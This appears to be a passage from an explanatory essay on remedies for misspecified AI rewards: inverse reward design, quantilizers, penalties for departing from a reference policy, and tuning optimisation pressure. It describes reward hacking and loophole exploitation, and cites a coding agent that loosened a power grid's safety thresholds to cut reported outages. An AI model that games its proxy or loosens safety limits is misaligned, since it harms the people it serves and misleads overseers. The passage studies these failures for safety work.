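When a robot plans for the worst case, its choices depend on which behaviour is assigned zero reward. If one action is worth zero under every candidate reward, another has a better worst case only if it is worth more than zero under all of them. Setting the zero at the starting position therefore makes a very uncertain robot stay put. In preliminary tests, setting it at the average behaviour in the training maps worked better, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

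The method can also protect against a flawed measure. In another experiment, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain on every training map, but on the test maps one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. Alice could have based her reward on either sensor and got the same results in training, so the robot headed for a target that both sensors identified.

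In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. It still mostly avoided lava when the designer's reward was a simple function of those numbers. The robot did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target and discard the evidence that it was something new.

This caution makes the robot avoid everything new, including a giant pot of gold. The robot may also learn the wrong lesson from a careless test. If it broke a vase in Alice's test room and she didn't notice, it would take her satisfaction as evidence that broken vases don't matter. The method protects against harm in situations that were missing from the tests, but not against harm that the designer overlooked during them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the true reward must be among the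 candidates, at least approximately, and that their model doesn't allow for systematic errors by designers.

Later work made the method easier to use. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each environment, then combines them by treating each as evidence about one true reward. This was easier for designers and gave better results than writing a single reward for all the environments. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the restriction to simple rewards. It requires only that a computer can assign probabilities to the candidate rewards and update them approximately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that a robot would eventually need to ask its designer about cases where the candidate rewards conflict, and that the answers would let it pick up the gold.

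### Choosing from the better ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a milder kind of agent called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would choose the most profitable plan. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as the trades that human brokers make, ranks them by expected profit and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%.

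The guarantee holds because a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% makes any plan at most 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If brokers' plans cause a crash once in a million times, the quantilizer's plans cause a crash at most once in 10,000 times, however profitable a crash would be. In general, choosing from the top fraction *q* multiplies the risk by at most 1/*q*. The next table gives the average score in standard deviations above the ordinary level, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

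| Share of plans the agent chooses from | Average score | Highest possible risk, if the ordinary risk is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Top one in a million | 4.95 | Certain |

Each tenfold increase in risk improves performance by less than the last. This makes mild settings attractive, but a quantilizer will rarely find a brilliant plan. If only one ordinary plan in a billion contains a certain insight, an agent that chooses from the top 1% will use it at most once in ten million choices.

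The bound is useful only for harms that are very rare in ordinary behaviour. A harm that occurs in 1% of ordinary plans could become certain. *When to use quantilization* defends the underlying assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Risks also add up over many choices. If each choice has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, a system that makes 10,000 independent choices has a 63% chance of causing at least one, compared with 1% for brokers who make as many. Krakovna and colleagues object that a quantilizer will still sometimes pick harmful actions, because nothing removes the incentive for them.

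### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers often train a system with a penalty for departing from a *reference policy*, a way of behaving that they already consider acceptable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how large the penalty has to be. They define reward hacking as occurring when a proxy correlates with true reward under the reference policy, but optimising it leads to less true reward than that policy earns.

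Let *r* be the correlation, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward under the reference policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − *r*²) × √χ²) / *r*

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. It grows very quickly when the new policy often does something the reference policy almost never does. The proxy consists of a part that follows true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. The subtracted term is the most a policy with that divergence could gain from the error.

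With a correlation of 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by 1.8 with a χ² of 4 must raise true reward by at least (1.8 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8, or 0.75. If further optimisation increases χ² to 16 and the proxy gain to 2.2, the subtracted term becomes 2.4. This exceeds the proxy gain, so an increase in true reward is no longer guaranteed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the penalty must therefore be stronger when the correlation is weaker.

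The same formula shows when a quantilizer is sure to help. Choosing from the top 1% gives a χ² of 99. If proxy scores follow a bell curve and their correlation with the true objective is 0.99, the true gain is at least 1.3 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula does not guarantee any gain.

Developers usually penalise changes in the probability of each action. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise changes in how often the system reaches each situation and what it does there. The two measures can differ greatly, since one different turning may put a car on unfamiliar roads for the rest of the day. To estimate the change, they trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the original's. They tested the method in several environments, including some with the faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues had designed. In every environment, their penalty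 led to better true reward. With the usual penalty, it was sometimes hard to find a setting that prevented reward hacking and still allowed much improvement.

The choice of χ² also matters. The model described earlier that exploited heavy-tailed errors with a KL divergence of only 0.15 has a χ² divergence of about 100,000, so it would incur a large penalty.

To set the penalty, developers need to know how well the proxy correlates with a true reward that they can't write down. They could ask people to judge a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, but a sample may miss rare, large errors. The guarantee is also only relative to the reference policy, so a system that must stay close to a mediocre one may end up only slightly better.

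### How much optimisation is the right amount

A proxy can be useful even if it contains very little information about what people want, as long as the system doesn't optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They start with policies that look equally good to someone who knows nothing about the world or about people's wishes. The agent is more likely to choose a policy the higher it scores on the proxy, and λ sets the optimisation pressure. They prove that, however small a positive amount of information is allowed, some proxy containing no more than that amount lets the agent do better than uninformed behaviour at some λ. The result requires only that some of these policies may actually be better than others.

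Suppose there are 1,000 such policies. Of these, 500 are worth 1 and score 1 on the proxy, and 499 are worth 0.8 and score 0. The last is a disaster worth 0, but it scores 2 by exploiting a loophole. The agent chooses each policy with probability proportional to e^(λ × score).

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of the disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.94 |
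| 2 | 1.3% | 0.96 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.02 |

Moderate pressure mostly moves the agent from mediocre policies to good ones, while strong pressure leads it to the loophole. The theorem shows that a suitable pressure exists for some proxy, but not that every proxy has one, and it gives no method for finding that pressure. Finding it requires checking the true results as the pressure rises, and in this example a thousand trials at a pressure of 2 would probably include about a dozen disasters. Marklund and colleagues also stress that holding a system back limits the good it can do, so they regard reducing the risk without sacrificing capability as an important open problem.

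### What designers must already know

None of these remedies requires a complete statement of what people want, but each requires some other knowledge. The coding agent that loosened a power grid's safety thresholds to reduce outages shows how important that knowledge is.

| Remedy | What designers must already know | When it would stop the grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising side effects | A sensible default, and which options a change closes off | The agent foresees a blackout and counts what it would rule out |
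| Revising the objective | Whether things are getting better or worse, in time to act | Engineers notice the growing risk while reported outages fall |
| Inverse reward design | What the tests covered, and a set of candidates that includes the true reward | The tests gave the agent no chance to change the thresholds |
| Quantilizing | A source of ordinary behaviour that is very rarely harmful | Engineers almost never loosen the thresholds |
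| Staying close to a reference policy | An acceptable policy, and how well the proxy tracks true reward under it | The reference policy almost never loosens the thresholds |

Revision looks weakest in this case, because everything the company measures improves until the blackout. The last two remedies look strongest, because the company can examine years of engineers' decisions without having to imagine what might go wrong. That advantage disappears when there is no ordinary behaviour to copy, as when a company wants an agent to design a new kind of grid. Inverse reward design is useful where the tests were narrow but well understood, but a new kind of grid would be full of things that weren't in the tests, and the agent might do nothing.

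The remedies can also support one another. A side-effect penalty or a limit on departures from ordinary behaviour would slow the system down, giving people more time to revise the objective. But every theorem here describes a system that already follows the relevant rule, and developers have to train a real system to follow it. Turner and colleagues observe that people can have a formula for a desirable motive without knowing how to instil it. They regard reliably instilling any chosen motive as the top technical challenge in AI alignment.
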